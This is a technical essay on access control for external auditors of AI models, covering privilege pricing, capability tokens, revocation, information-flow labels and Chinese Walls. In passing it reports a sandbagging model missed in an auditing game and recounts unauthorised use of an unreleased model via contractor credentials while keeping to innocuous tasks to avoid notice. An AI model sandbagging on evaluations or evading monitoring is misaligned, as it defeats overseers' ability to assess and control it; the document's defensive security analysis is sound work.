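| Privilege | Price | Sufficient for tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A. Control the exact tokens of the prompt and the start of the reply | 1 | 1 |
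| B. Read log-probabilities of named tokens | 1 | 2, 3 |
| C. Read the input of one weight matrix in layer 40 | 2 | 4 |
| D. Read the output of the same matrix | 2 | 5 |
| E. Read the activations that layer 40 passes to layer 41 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| F. Fine-tune an adapter and query the result | 6 | 5 |
| G. Read gradients with respect to the input | 4 | 3 |

Choosing the lowest-scoring privilege for each task separately gives A, B, C and D, with a total score of 6. But C and D together reveal the weight matrix, so the developer has to reject this grant. Tasks 1 and 2 require A and B, and B also covers task 3, so G is unnecessary. The remaining tasks, 4 and 5, can be covered by E, which scores 5, or by C and F, which together score 8. The lowest-scoring permissible grant is therefore A, B and E, with a total score of 7.

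The alternative A, B, C and F has a total score of 10. It and the best grant each contain something the other lacks, so without scores we couldn't say which is the least privilege. If the developer lowered the score for fine-tuning from 6 to 2, the alternative's total would fall to 6, and it would beat the current best grant, which totals 7.

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found that such ties are common in real systems. Xu generated tasks from the structure of the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, then computed every minimal sufficient grant for each task. About 30% to 33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had several minimal grants, none of which contained another. For Google the figure was 3.2%. For example, a program can read the metadata of a Google BigQuery project with either a permission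 that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only one that covers 565. The tasks were not drawn from observed use, so the rates may differ in practice.

A single risk score can hide these choices. Microsoft assigns its highest privilege level, 4, to two permissions that would each suffice for one of the tasks, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) and the other reaches 11. Xu also ranked grants by four measures, including the number of operations and the number of services they reach. For 28.7% of the tied pairs in Google's tables, two of the measures gave opposite rankings. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which in the example would mean showing both the grant with layer activations and the one with fine-tuning.

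### Why the problem is hard in general

The example is a version of the set cover problem. Each privilege covers a set of tasks, and the aim is to cover all the tasks with the lowest total penalty. Set cover is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The full problem includes set cover as a special case, so it is at least as hard.

A common shortcut is to keep choosing the privilege with the lowest score per newly covered task. In the example, this picks B, then A, then C or D at 2 each. Choosing either C or D forbids the other, so the program must also add E, for a total score of 9 instead of 7. When no combinations are forbidden, there is a guaranteed limit on how far the shortcut's total can exceed the lowest possible total, but forbidden combinations make even deciding whether a permissible grant exists NP-hard.

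This matters little for a typical audit. Seven privileges allow only 128 possible grants, and a computer can search the roughly one billion that 30 privileges allow. Xu's exact search did not reach its limit on any of the tasks. Searching becomes harder if the developer treats every layer of every model as a separate privilege, but grouping layers that pose the same risk keeps the number of combinations small.

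### Audits with unforeseeable needs

Evaluators cannot list the tasks of an exploratory audit in advance, since its purpose is to find problems nobody has thought of. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* recommends giving researchers "minimal sufficient access", but its literature analysis and interviews found that the access they need varies greatly between research areas. Needs can also change during an audit, when early results suggest new tests. Listing tasks also has the drawback of showing the developer what the evaluator suspects.

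The prices are also judgements. Parkinson and colleagues describe theirs as signals set by administrators, not estimates of loss. They trace the idea of pricing access to a 2004 report by JASON, a group that advises the US government. The report proposed a unit equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day. No comparable unit exists for a layer of activations. The optimisation also doesn't account for a danger that the audit misses because the grant was too narrow.

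One answer is to grant access in stages. If one audit in five needs fine-tuning, starting with A, B and E and adding F only when necessary gives an average score of 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.2, compared with 13 for granting all four at the start. At each stage, the developer has to check for forbidden combinations among all the privileges the evaluator has ever held. Otherwise an evaluator could record the inputs of a matrix under C, give up C, and then record the outputs for the same prompts under D. In Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for AI agents, a session likewise keeps some properties of past access after that access ends.

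Their proposal also allows for needs that emerge during a task. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more within an envelope that its owner has approved in advance. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of access, and the price of further access rises as the agent approaches one. If a forbidden combination has three parts, holding one multiplies prices by 1.5 and holding two multiplies them by 3, but the agent can never buy the third. Parkinson and colleagues present this as a concept and leave open how well it works. For evaluators, the envelope would mean that the two sides don't have to negotiate each request.

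It is hard to decide what evidence should justify escalating an evaluator's access. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, a rule that evaluators must find suspicious transcripts before reading activations would have hidden the probe's evidence against the sandbagging model Cedar. To avoid this, a developer could also grant the next level of access in a random share of audits, whatever the earlier results. Human approval is not a reliable filter either. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. A developer might instead refuse too many requests, because it has an interest in what the audit finds.

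The remaining option is a broad default set that the developer checks once for forbidden combinations and then grants for every audit. In the example, it could include everything except C or everything except D. Either set costs 19, nearly three times the minimum, but requires no predictions and reveals nothing about the evaluator's plans. The extra cost is hard to justify for fine-tuning, but A and B together cost only 2. A sensible compromise is to include low-cost privileges by default and grant high-cost ones in stages.

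*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging least-privilege systems by the attacks they prevent, their false denials and the burden they place on users. A developer can apply this to evaluators by recording every refused request and the test that the refusal stopped. If refusing the same privilege keeps blocking useful tests, that privilege belongs in the default set.

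## Capabilities, delegation and time limits

A role or rule determines what Ana's probe script may do, but the gateway also has to recognise that right when a request arrives. It can look up the script's identity on a list, or the script can present a token that grants the right to whoever holds it. Computer scientists call such a token a capability, and it is unrelated to the text tokens that a model processes. The choice between lists and tokens affects how easily an evaluator can pass on part of its access and how easily the developer can take that access back.

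### Lists and tokens

Some earlier machines had similar features, but the word "capability" dates from 1966, according to the history *Early Capability Architectures*. Dennis and Van Horn (1966) used it in a design for a computer shared by many people. In this design, every running computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to one object and gives the permitted actions, such as R for data that the computation may read and RW for data that it may also change. Another mark shows whether the computation owns the object, which allows it to delete the object or let other computations use it.

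A program uses a capability by giving its position in the list. If entry 3 points to the activations of layer 40, the program passes the number 3 to the supervisor, the machine's core software, which reads the entry. The program cannot access layer 41 because none of its entries points there, and it cannot forge an entry because only the supervisor can change the list. Opaque handles in confidential computing use the same idea.

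In an access matrix, a C-list is a row and an access list is a column. The column for layer 40 shows everyone who may read it, and the developer can end Ben's access by deleting his name. The row for Ana's script shows everything the script can do, which makes least privilege easy to check. Once people can store tokens in files and email them, however, nobody has a complete record of who can read layer 40.

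### The confused deputy

Access control lists have their own weakness when one program works for several people. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the right to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

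The compiler had authority from both its own licence and the user who ran it, but it could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but the command covered only files, and some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

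The same thing could happen to a test harness, the program that feeds tests to a model and stores the results. Suppose a developer runs one harness for all its evaluators, and the harness can read every checkpoint and write to every results folder. Ben may test only checkpoint C, but he asks the harness to run his probe on checkpoint D, which belongs to another organisation's audit. If the gateway checks only the harness's identity, it allows the request. Ben could also name the harness's usage log as his output file and erase the record of what he did. A programmer could add a check against each trick but, as Hardy found, would have to anticipate every sensitive file, including files that do not exist yet.

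With capabilities, Ben sends one token for checkpoint C and another for his results folder, and the harness uses only those two for his job. A harness that tried every token it held until one worked would bring the problem back. The model under test can also cause the problem, because the harness reads the model's output and may act on it. A file name in that output should therefore not give the model access to anything beyond what the tokens for its test allow.

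Hardy, whose company made a capability-based operating system, argued that capabilities have to be the foundation of a system. He said that some systems that added them to older mechanisms had ended up with the disadvantages of both, which outweighed the benefits. An AI developer can hardly follow this advice in full because its cloud services already rely on identities and roles, but it can require a token for every request at the gateway in front of the model.

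### Narrowing a token

Suppose the developer gives Ana a token for reading layers 20 to 40 of checkpoint C until 30 June. Her script needs only layer 40, and only this afternoon. Under OAuth, which *AIP* (2026) calls the most widely deployed authorisation framework, only the issuing server can narrow a token. Ana would have to request a narrower one, and if she were in a hurry she might give the script her own token instead.

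Attenuation lets the holder of a token make a weaker one herself. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) showed in *Macaroons* how to do this with little computation. A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats, and a code that protects the list. The code is computed with HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message. Nobody can compute the code without the key, and the code does not reveal the key.

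The developer's gateway keeps a secret key K. To make Ana's token, it picks a random identifier N and computes

h₀ = HMAC(K, N)

h₁ = HMAC(h₀, "read; checkpoint C; layers 20 to 40; until 30 June").

Ana receives N, the caveat and h₁. She then adds a caveat of her own by using h₁ as the key:

h₂ = HMAC(h₁, "layer 40; until 18:00 today").

She gives the script N, both caveats and h₂, but keeps h₁ to herself. The script attaches them to each request. The gateway recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with h₂ and checks the request against both caveats. If the script deleted the second caveat, it would need h₁ to make the code match, and it cannot compute h₁ from h₂.

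Ana cannot widen her own token either. If she added a caveat that allowed layers 1 to 100, the original limit of 20 to 40 would still apply. In general, if Cᵢ is the set of requests that satisfy caveat i, a token with k caveats permits

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ,

and another caveat can only shrink this set.

Passing tokens around cannot create a right that the developer never issued, which makes the safety question much easier to answer. To look for forbidden combinations, the developer can assume that everyone at the evaluator holds every token ever issued to anyone there, and check that one set. Fine-tuning needs separate analysis because it creates new objects, and the developer has to issue new tokens for them.

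Macaroons work for anyone who holds them, so a script that prints its token in a log file gives every reader of the log access. Caveats can reduce this risk by limiting the token to one network address. They can also require fresh proof from a third party. For example, the gateway could refuse Ana's token unless her employer's server had confirmed that day that she was still on the project.

*AGENTCAP* (2026), a proposal for AI agents, has the gateway check the identity of whoever presents the token. It also limits how far a token can travel. A derived token must have the same action and resource as its parent, and must satisfy

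b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

where b is the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further handovers allowed. The primes mark the derived token. Because d falls at every step, the chain has to end. Taken by itself, however, this rule would not let Ana go from 21 layers to one, because the resource has to stay the same. The developer would need to treat each layer as a separate resource and issue 21 tokens.

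Only a service that knows the secret key K can verify a macaroon. The later Biscuit format uses public-key signatures instead, and *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes how a service can check such a token locally. This would help a developer that runs its models with several cloud providers and does not want to give each of them the secret key. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that the only real advantages of macaroons over some older, more elaborate systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. Madden (2024) adds that macaroons have no formal standard.

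### Expiry and revocation

Let s be the time when a token becomes valid, e its expiry and r the time when the developer revokes it (infinity if that never happens). A use at time t is valid only if

s ≤ t < min(e, r).

For a derived token, the same condition must hold for every token in the chain, so the script's access starts at the latest start time and ends at the earliest expiry or revocation. The table shows the example over one day.

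| Time on 12 March | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The developer issues Ana's token | Ana can read layers 20 to 40 |
| 14:00 | Ana derives a token for her script | The script can read layer 40 until 18:00 |
| 14:05 | The script requests layer 40 | The gateway allows it |
| 14:06 | The script requests layer 30 | The gateway refuses, because of Ana's caveat |
| 15:30 | The script's token turns up in a shared log, and the developer revokes identifier N | Both tokens stop working |
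| 15:31 | The script requests layer 40 again | The gateway refuses |

Ana loses her own access at 15:30 because both tokens share the identifier N. The developer could have revoked only the script's token if Ana had given it a separate identifier that the gateway could look up.

Expiry is easy to enforce because the token contains the date and the gateway has a clock. Revocation happens after the token has left the developer, so the gateway has to hear about it from somewhere else. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation as extremely hard or even impossible when the receiver checks tokens entirely offline. According to *ZeroGate* (2026), a disconnected checker can accept that its information may be out of date, refuse all requests, or rely on a guaranteed limit to the delay. If news of a revocation takes at most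 δ to arrive, the last possible use comes before

min(e, r + δ).

If the news never arrives, only the expiry date ends the access.

A common compromise is to issue tokens that last about five minutes and make the holder refresh them. Once the developer revokes access, the next refresh fails. Refreshing adds some delay, which grows with the length of the chain if each token depends on the one above it. Most evaluators will not need short-lived tokens, since the developer runs the gateway and can check a revocation list at every request. Revoking tokens that are checked offline is a more serious problem when the model runs in a facility that the developer does not control.

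The rule also treats each use as instantaneous. Suppose Ana's right to fine-tune expires at midnight and she starts a six-hour training job at 23:00. The job passes the check and runs until 05:00. To prevent this, the gateway has to apply the rule to the whole job. It can refuse a job that would finish after e, but r is not known in advance, so the gateway has to keep checking while the job runs.

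### Leases, temporal roles and usage control

Computer scientists have several models for access that changes over time. Each handles a different part of the problem, though none was designed for AI evaluators.

Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of shared files. While a lease lasts, usually for a short period, the server does not change the file without the holder's approval. If the holder crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out before changing the file. *ZeroGate* points out that an expiry date resembles a lease but does not by itself keep the holder's copy consistent with the server's. A lease on checkpoint C could help an evaluator by preventing the developer from replacing the checkpoint with an updated version halfway through a test.

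Temporal role-based access control, which Elisa Bertino and colleagues proposed around 2000, switches roles on and off on a schedule, and a change to one role can trigger a change to another. A developer could enable the auditor role on weekdays while its security staff are at work, then automatically enable a role for reviewing results for two weeks after the audit ends. The schedule applies to everyone in the role, so it is a poor way to limit a single script.

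In Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's usage control model, the system can check conditions before a use and again during it, and the use itself can change the values that the next check depends on. For Ana's training job, the server could check every minute that her grant is still valid, that she has computing budget left and that the monitoring software is running. If any check fails, the server stops the job.

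| Mechanism | What ends the access | Checks during a long job | Counts use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date in a token | A fixed time | No | No |
| Lease | A short period, unless the holder renews it | At each renewal | No |
| Temporal role | A schedule or trigger | Only if the server also stops running jobs | No |
| Usage control | Any failed condition | Yes | Yes |

When Dennis and Van Horn introduced capabilities, they also gave each user a budget of computing resources and had the supervisor act when someone exceeded it. A budget B for evaluators could count queries, computing time or bytes. The server allows a request that uses an amount c only if c ≤ B, and then subtracts c from B. At 33 kB per layer for each token of text, as in the earlier example, Ana's 21 layers would use up a budget of 1 GB after about 1,450 tokens, while the script's single layer would last for about 30,500.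 Narrowing the script's access token therefore also leaves more of Ana's budget for other tests.

The server has to check the budget and subtract the amount used in one step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both use the last query. Delegation can also multiply a budget, because the condition b′ ≤ b in *AGENTCAP* would allow Ana, with 1,000 calls, to give ten scripts 1,000 calls each. To hold the total at 1,000, the gateway has to count every call against Ana's budget as well as the script's. The gateway has to keep the count because a token's holder could present an old copy with an outdated balance. *AGENTCAP* therefore uses both fixed signed claims and the gateway's current records of budgets and revocations.

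Continuous checks make the reference monitor larger and harder to test. They are worth the added complexity for fine-tuning jobs and for tests in which the model has tools or an internet connection. An expiry date and a query count are enough for reading a few log-probabilities.

### What expiry cannot undo

Expiry and revocation stop future requests, but they do not erase what evaluators have learned, or delete activations and exported adapters from their computers. An adapter is of little use without the original weights, but it would work again if those weights leaked or if the evaluator later gained access to a service that accepts uploaded adapters. A contract can require the evaluator to delete such files, but the developer's gateway cannot check that it did.

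Time limits are most useful when the danger comes from continued use, as with queries to a helpful-only model. They help less when the danger comes from the data that the gateway returns, as with activations. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, an evaluator with a one-hour token and no data budget could download 450 GB of activations, whereas a 1 GB budget would limit the total to 1 GB even if the token lasted a year. For activations, the developer should therefore put more effort into setting the data budget than the expiry date.

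### The cost of short windows

Hurel and colleagues base their proposed controls on established security principles, including time-bound access. A short access window limits the damage from stolen credentials and forgotten accounts, but it can also leave auditors too little time to find problems. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, for example, the blue team missed a sandbagging model partly because it ran out of time.

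Replication suffers even more, because doubts about a result often arise after publication. Another researcher might suspect that Ana's probe reacts to double negatives rather than deception. A few control prompts would test this, but someone has to run them on checkpoint C with access to layer 40. If Ana's access has ended and the developer has deleted the checkpoint, nobody can run the test.

The developer can avoid much of the conflict by setting a token's lifetime separately from the grant's. Five-minute tokens can refresh automatically throughout a grant of 20 business days, the norm in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the evaluator loses no working time. A ten-hour overnight run would need 120 refreshes, so the script should retry any that fail. A stolen token would stop working within minutes unless the thief could refresh it too.

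The grant could include a right to return in case of later disputes. For example, Ana might be able to reopen her access for five days at any time in the following year, with the same privileges on the same checkpoint, if an independent reviewer confirms that a published result is in doubt. No valid token would exist in the meantime, so none could be stolen. The developer would have to store the checkpoint for a year, which would cost little for a file of about a terabyte. The reviewer should decide whether to reopen access because the developer may prefer to leave an unfavourable result unconfirmed. Bytes that Ana received during the original audit should still count against her data budget. A new line of investigation would need a new grant, since it may require other privileges.

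### Contractor access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

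Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes a Bloomberg story on how a group gained access to Mythos. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that evaluated the models. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, had revealed that format. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, and that it kept to tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice.

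Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had detected no breach beyond that environment or compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. These accounts do not establish which models the contractor was supposed to use, whether the contract work had ended, or how the server checked requests.

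If Bloomberg's source is right, a general permission to evaluate models and a guessed address were enough to use Mythos. Hardy had criticised arrangements like this, in which a program gets an object's name through one mechanism and permission to use it through another. The rule most likely to have stopped the group is least privilege for each model, under which the gateway refuses any request without a token for that particular model, even if the address is correct.

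A time limit would have done less, because the group got in on the first day and expiry would have kept it out only if the contractor's work had already ended. Tying the token to the contractor's device would have stopped the others from using it directly, but the contractor could still have entered prompts for them. Monitoring prompt content would probably have missed requests for simple websites. Comparing each account's assigned task with the models it used could have exposed the group at its first request, regardless of the prompt.

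A rule for each model would not stop leaks by people who are entitled to use it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, considered a leak almost inevitable. He estimated that thousands of people at the roughly 40 companies with access could probably use Mythos. To limit such leaks, the developer needs tokens tied to individual users and a quick way to revoke them. Revocation depends on someone noticing the misuse, and according to Bloomberg's source, the group behind the leak still had access when the story came out.

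## Need-to-know as control of information flow

Expiry dates and data budgets limit what Ana's probe script can take from the gateway, but not where the results go afterwards. Suppose the script runs on the developer's servers. It sends the model 1,000 of the evaluator's secret test prompts, reads the activations of layer 40 and computes a deception score between 0 and 1 for each prompt. Every request is legitimate, but Ana can still save the table of scores in a folder that a rival developer's staff can open.

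Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, noted that most access control mechanisms regulate immediate access to an object but not where its information goes afterwards. Flow control adds a label that records who may receive a piece of data and anything computed from it, and the system checks this label at every transfer. The theory comes from work for armed forces, banks and programming languages, so its application to evaluators here is an illustration.

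### Levels, compartments and combined labels

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave need-to-know a mathematical form. In their model, every file has a classification and a set of categories, such as project numbers. Every running program has a clearance and a set of categories it needs to know. Access counts as a compromise if the program lacks either the clearance or the need. For Ana's audit, the developer might choose these labels:

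| Item or person | Level | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Secret | model |
| Test prompts | Confidential | test |
| Ana | Secret | model, test |
| Ben | Secret | test |
| The developer's engineer | Secret | model |

Ben's clearance is high enough for the weights, but he cannot open them because he lacks the category "model". The engineer cannot open the test prompts, even though they are classified lower than the weights.

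The model also restricts writing. A program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as that of every input the program reads, and the file has all of those inputs' categories. This stops a script that has read the weights from saving notes in a public folder. The rule is crude because the system does not track how a program uses its inputs. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) explains that the system therefore has to treat every possible flow of information as an actual one. For example, a script that has read the weights cannot write even today's date to a public file.

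Denning's model gives a label to each result. If a program combines data with levels l₁ and l₂ and category sets K₁ and K₂, the result gets

(l₁, K₁) ⊕ (l₂, K₂) = (max(l₁, l₂), K₁ ∪ K₂).

This is the least upper bound of the two labels, the lowest one that keeps the restrictions of both. The activations depend on the weights and the prompts, so their label, and that of the score table, is

(secret, {model}) ⊕ (confidential, {test}) = (secret, {model, test}).

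Ana can read the table, but Ben and the engineer cannot. A set of labels is a lattice if every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. With a lattice, the system can label the result of any computation, however many inputs it has. The number of possible labels doubles with each new category, but organisations use few of them. Sandhu describes a military system with four levels and eight projects, which used only 21 of the 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 possible labels.

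Information can also flow without anyone copying data. Suppose Ana's script sends Ben an empty message if the average score is above 0.5. Ben can tell whether the average is above 0.5 by whether the message arrives. Denning calls this an implicit flow. One remedy is to raise the program's label whenever it makes a decision based on secret data, so that anything it writes as a result inherits the restriction. Another is to check the program in advance. Denning and Denning showed in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* that a compiler can prove that a program's public results do not depend on its confidential inputs.

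### Why strict separation forbids every finding

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined noninterference, the strictest form of separation. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This means that removing the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must leave the second group's output unchanged.

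A version for secret data changes the secret instead of the commands. Let θ be the model's weights, x the test prompts and P what the public sees. Noninterference then requires

P(θ, x) = P(θ′, x) for all possible weights θ and θ′.

An audit that satisfied noninterference would publish the same result for an honest model and a deceptive one. Any informative finding violates the condition, even if the evaluator used only ordinary queries. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, note that outside AI, noninterference also rules out publishing an average salary or checking a password, since even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026) relax the condition in *INTCC*, a system for running one party's code on another's data, because the strict version often makes a system unusable.

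Noninterference is still the right requirement between parties that have no need to share information. If two evaluators test the same model separately, neither should be able to find out what the other is doing. A shared job queue that shows everyone's job names would violate this requirement, because deleting one evaluator's jobs would change what the other sees.

### Rules for releasing a result

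Since some information has to get out, the policy needs a rule for declassification, the deliberate release of data that its label would otherwise hold back. Sabelfeld and Sands sort such rules by what they release, who releases it, where in the system and when. A rule for Ana's table might be:

- **What:** the average of the 1,000 scores, rounded to two decimals.
- **Who:** the developer and the evaluator together.
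- **Where:** one small release program, with no other way out of the server.
- **When:** once, after the last test run.

The "what" part has a formal version called delimited release. If g is the function whose result the rule allows out, then

g(θ, x) = g(θ′, x) must imply P(θ, x) = P(θ′, x).

Two models with the same rounded average must therefore look identical to the public. If g always gives the same result, the condition reduces to noninterference.

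A release with N possible results reveals at most log₂ N bits. The table compares four releases from Ana's test, using the earlier example of a layer with 16,384 activations of two bytes each.

| Release | Most it can reveal | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail at a fixed threshold | 1 bit | Accept or doubt the verdict |
| Average score to two decimals | 6.7 bits | Compare models; apply a different threshold |
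| Plot with one point per prompt, to two decimals | 832 bytes | See whether a few odd prompts drive the average |
| One raw activation vector per prompt | 32.8 MB | Try a different probe |

The number of bits in a release doesn't measure the harm it can do. A one-bit "fail" may delay a product launch, while megabytes of activations may mean nothing to most readers. The smallest release is also not always the best. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, a pass/fail verdict would have hidden the false alarm that double negatives caused. One solution is to publish the average score, give the plot of scores to an independent reviewer and keep the raw vectors on the developer's servers. The release program should draw the plot from rounded scores, because some image files store the exact position of every point.

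A release that is safe once can become unsafe when repeated. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may reveal four digits of a credit card number per purchase. An attacker can ask for different digits each time and collect the whole number. Similarly, if Ben could choose the threshold, seven pass/fail verdicts would be enough for him to find the average to two decimals, because 2⁷ = 128 exceeds the 101 possible values.

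Ben could also recover a single score from two averages. Suppose the average is 0.310000 over all 1,000 prompts and 0.309409 without prompt 17. The score of prompt 17 is then

1,000 × 0.310000 − 999 × 0.309409 ≈ 0.90.

If the program rounds both averages to two decimals, Ben gets 0.31 twice and learns nothing useful about prompt 17. The rule must therefore specify the prompts, the threshold, the rounding and the number of releases in advance.

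Ana can also misuse the rule through the probe, which she designs. She could make its "deception score" depend only on the 17th number in each activation vector, and the release program would then publish information about that number. Computer scientists call a release mechanism robust if an attacker who interferes with it learns no more than one who only watches. An evaluator's mechanism can't be fully robust, since choosing the test is the evaluator's job. The developer can review the probe before the first release, or limit the number of releases, since a hundred rounded averages contain at most 84 bytes.

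Delimited release can also fail when evaluators publish a hash of the score table so that nobody can change the results later. If g is the hash, which practically always differs between two tables, the condition above rules out almost nothing, and even a program that published the whole table would satisfy it. Sabelfeld and Sands describe the same flaw with a hashed password. The "where" part of the rule prevents this, because only the release program can send anything out, and it sends only the hash.

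### A table with two owners

Bell and LaPadula's labels work best if everyone trusts one authority to assign them. In an audit, the developer would probably be that authority, and it could add the category "test" to its engineer's clearance. The labels would then not stop the test prompts from entering the developer's next training run.

Myers and Liskov's *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* describes data labels for parties that distrust each other. In its example, Bob prepares his tax return with a firm's software. He wants to keep his income secret from the firm, and the firm wants to keep its database of tax-saving methods secret from him. Each side attaches its own policy to its data, in the form "owner: readers". When a program combines the data, the result carries both policies, and a person may read it only if both allow it. An owner can relax its own policy but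 not the other side's.

Here is how this would work in Ana's audit:

| Data | Label | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | {Developer: Developer} | The developer |
| Test prompts | {Evaluator: Ana, Ben} | Ana and Ben |
| Activations on the test prompts | {Developer: Developer; Evaluator: Ana, Ben} | Nobody |
| The same activations, after the developer adds Ana to its policy | {Developer: Developer, Ana; Evaluator: Ana, Ben} | Ana |
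| Score table | {Developer: Developer, Ana; Evaluator: Ana, Ben} | Ana |
| Average score, after the developer removes its policy | {Evaluator: Ana, Ben} | Ana and Ben |
| Average score, after the evaluator also removes its policy | { } | Everyone |

Letting Ana read activations is itself a small declassification, because the developer has to add her to its policy. The developer's engineers cannot read these activations, even though the company's own model produced them, because activations can reveal the prompts the model was given.

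Joint ownership gives each side a veto. A developer that disliked the average score could refuse to remove its policy, and nobody could publish the result. In the tax example, the firm gives its authority to the part of the software that releases the finished form, and that part removes the firm's policy automatically. To prevent a veto, a developer could likewise give its authority to the release program before the audit starts, and the program would then release the agreed average whatever it turned out to be.

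The parties can also make releases conditional on each other. *Decentralized Delimited Release* describes two web services willing to swap address books only if both provide their share. An evaluator could offer a similar exchange: once the average is public, the developer receives the prompts its model failed. The developer could use them to fix the model, although the evaluator would need new prompts for the next audit.

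Myers and Liskov acknowledge that Bob could learn about the firm's database by submitting many tax returns and comparing the results. They suggest that the firm charge more per return than the information is worth. A developer cannot easily put a price on what an average score reveals about its model, so limiting the number of releases is more practical.

Their scheme also requires a machine that enforces the labels. If the software ran on a computer that Bob controlled, he could copy the database. In an audit, the developer usually owns the servers, so without further protection its administrators could read the evaluator's test prompts from memory, whatever the label.

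### Evaluators with competing clients

Charnock and colleagues' concern about evaluators passing know-how between developers has a close parallel in finance, where an analyst who advises one oil company should not see another's secrets. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned the financial industry's practice into a formal model. They group files by company and put competing companies into the same conflict-of-interest class. A person may open a file if they have already opened files from that company, or if they have opened nothing in its conflict class. The analyst may therefore choose any oil company first, but cannot then open a competitor's files.

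Under a Chinese Wall, access depends on what a person has already opened, rather than on fixed labels as in the Bell–LaPadula model. The computer therefore has to record what each person opens, and two analysts with the same job and clearance can have different rights.

Suppose an evaluator has five staff and audits two competing developers, North and South, at the same time. Each audit requires a probe test, a fine-tuning test and a hacking test, and each staff member is trained to run one of the three.

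| | Skill | Best assignment under a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Probes | North |
| Ben | Fine-tuning | North |
| Carla | Hacking tests | North |
| Dan | Hacking tests | South |
| Eve | Fine-tuning | South |

Brewer and Nash proved that the minimum number of people needed equals the number of companies in the largest conflict class, which here is two. The theorem does not account for skills, so the evaluator can fall short even though it seems to have more than enough staff. Once Ana has read North's activations, she cannot then read South's, so South gets no probe test. The evaluator can complete five of the six tests, but could complete all six without a wall. If every person has one skill, covering three skills takes six people for two developers and 15 for five.

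If North's audit starts first and Eve helps Ben with the fine-tuning, South loses that test as well. If Ben falls ill instead, only Eve could replace him, but she has already seen South's data. Brewer and Nash discuss a similar case, in which a manager wants an analyst to cover for a sick colleague and can allow it only after checking what the analyst has already opened.

The evaluator could hire a second probe expert, but one may be hard to find. Or Ana could write the probe software and instructions before she sees either developer's data, and Dan could run the test at South. This keeps the wall in place, but Dan may miss the kind of calibration error that misled the team in the auditing game.

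Brewer and Nash's remedy is to sanitise information by disguising which company it came from, and then open it to everyone. They warn that this works only if there is enough data to hide the source. With two clients it can't work, because Ana knows that any anonymous result from outside her own audit must come from South. The evaluator would have to remove sensitive content as well as the name, which might leave only what it plans to publish anyway.

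Brewer and Nash also forbid anyone to write to one company's files while they can read another's. Suppose Ana works for North and a hospital, while Dan works for South and the same hospital. Without this rule, a program Ana runs could copy North's data into the hospital's folder, where Dan could read it. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objects that a consultant who has read two clients' files can then write nothing at all. He would apply the rule to programs instead of people. Ana could then work for both North and the hospital, but each program she runs could use only one client's data.

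This distinction also shows what a computerised wall can achieve. Sandhu points out that a dishonest consultant can always pass on secrets by telephone, so the computer can protect only against faulty or malicious software. An evaluator could extend this argument and let Ana serve both North and South, using separate programs for each, under a contract that forbids her to share what she learns. South would get its probe test, but both developers would have to trust Ana to keep their secrets. She might also use North's ideas at South without realising it.

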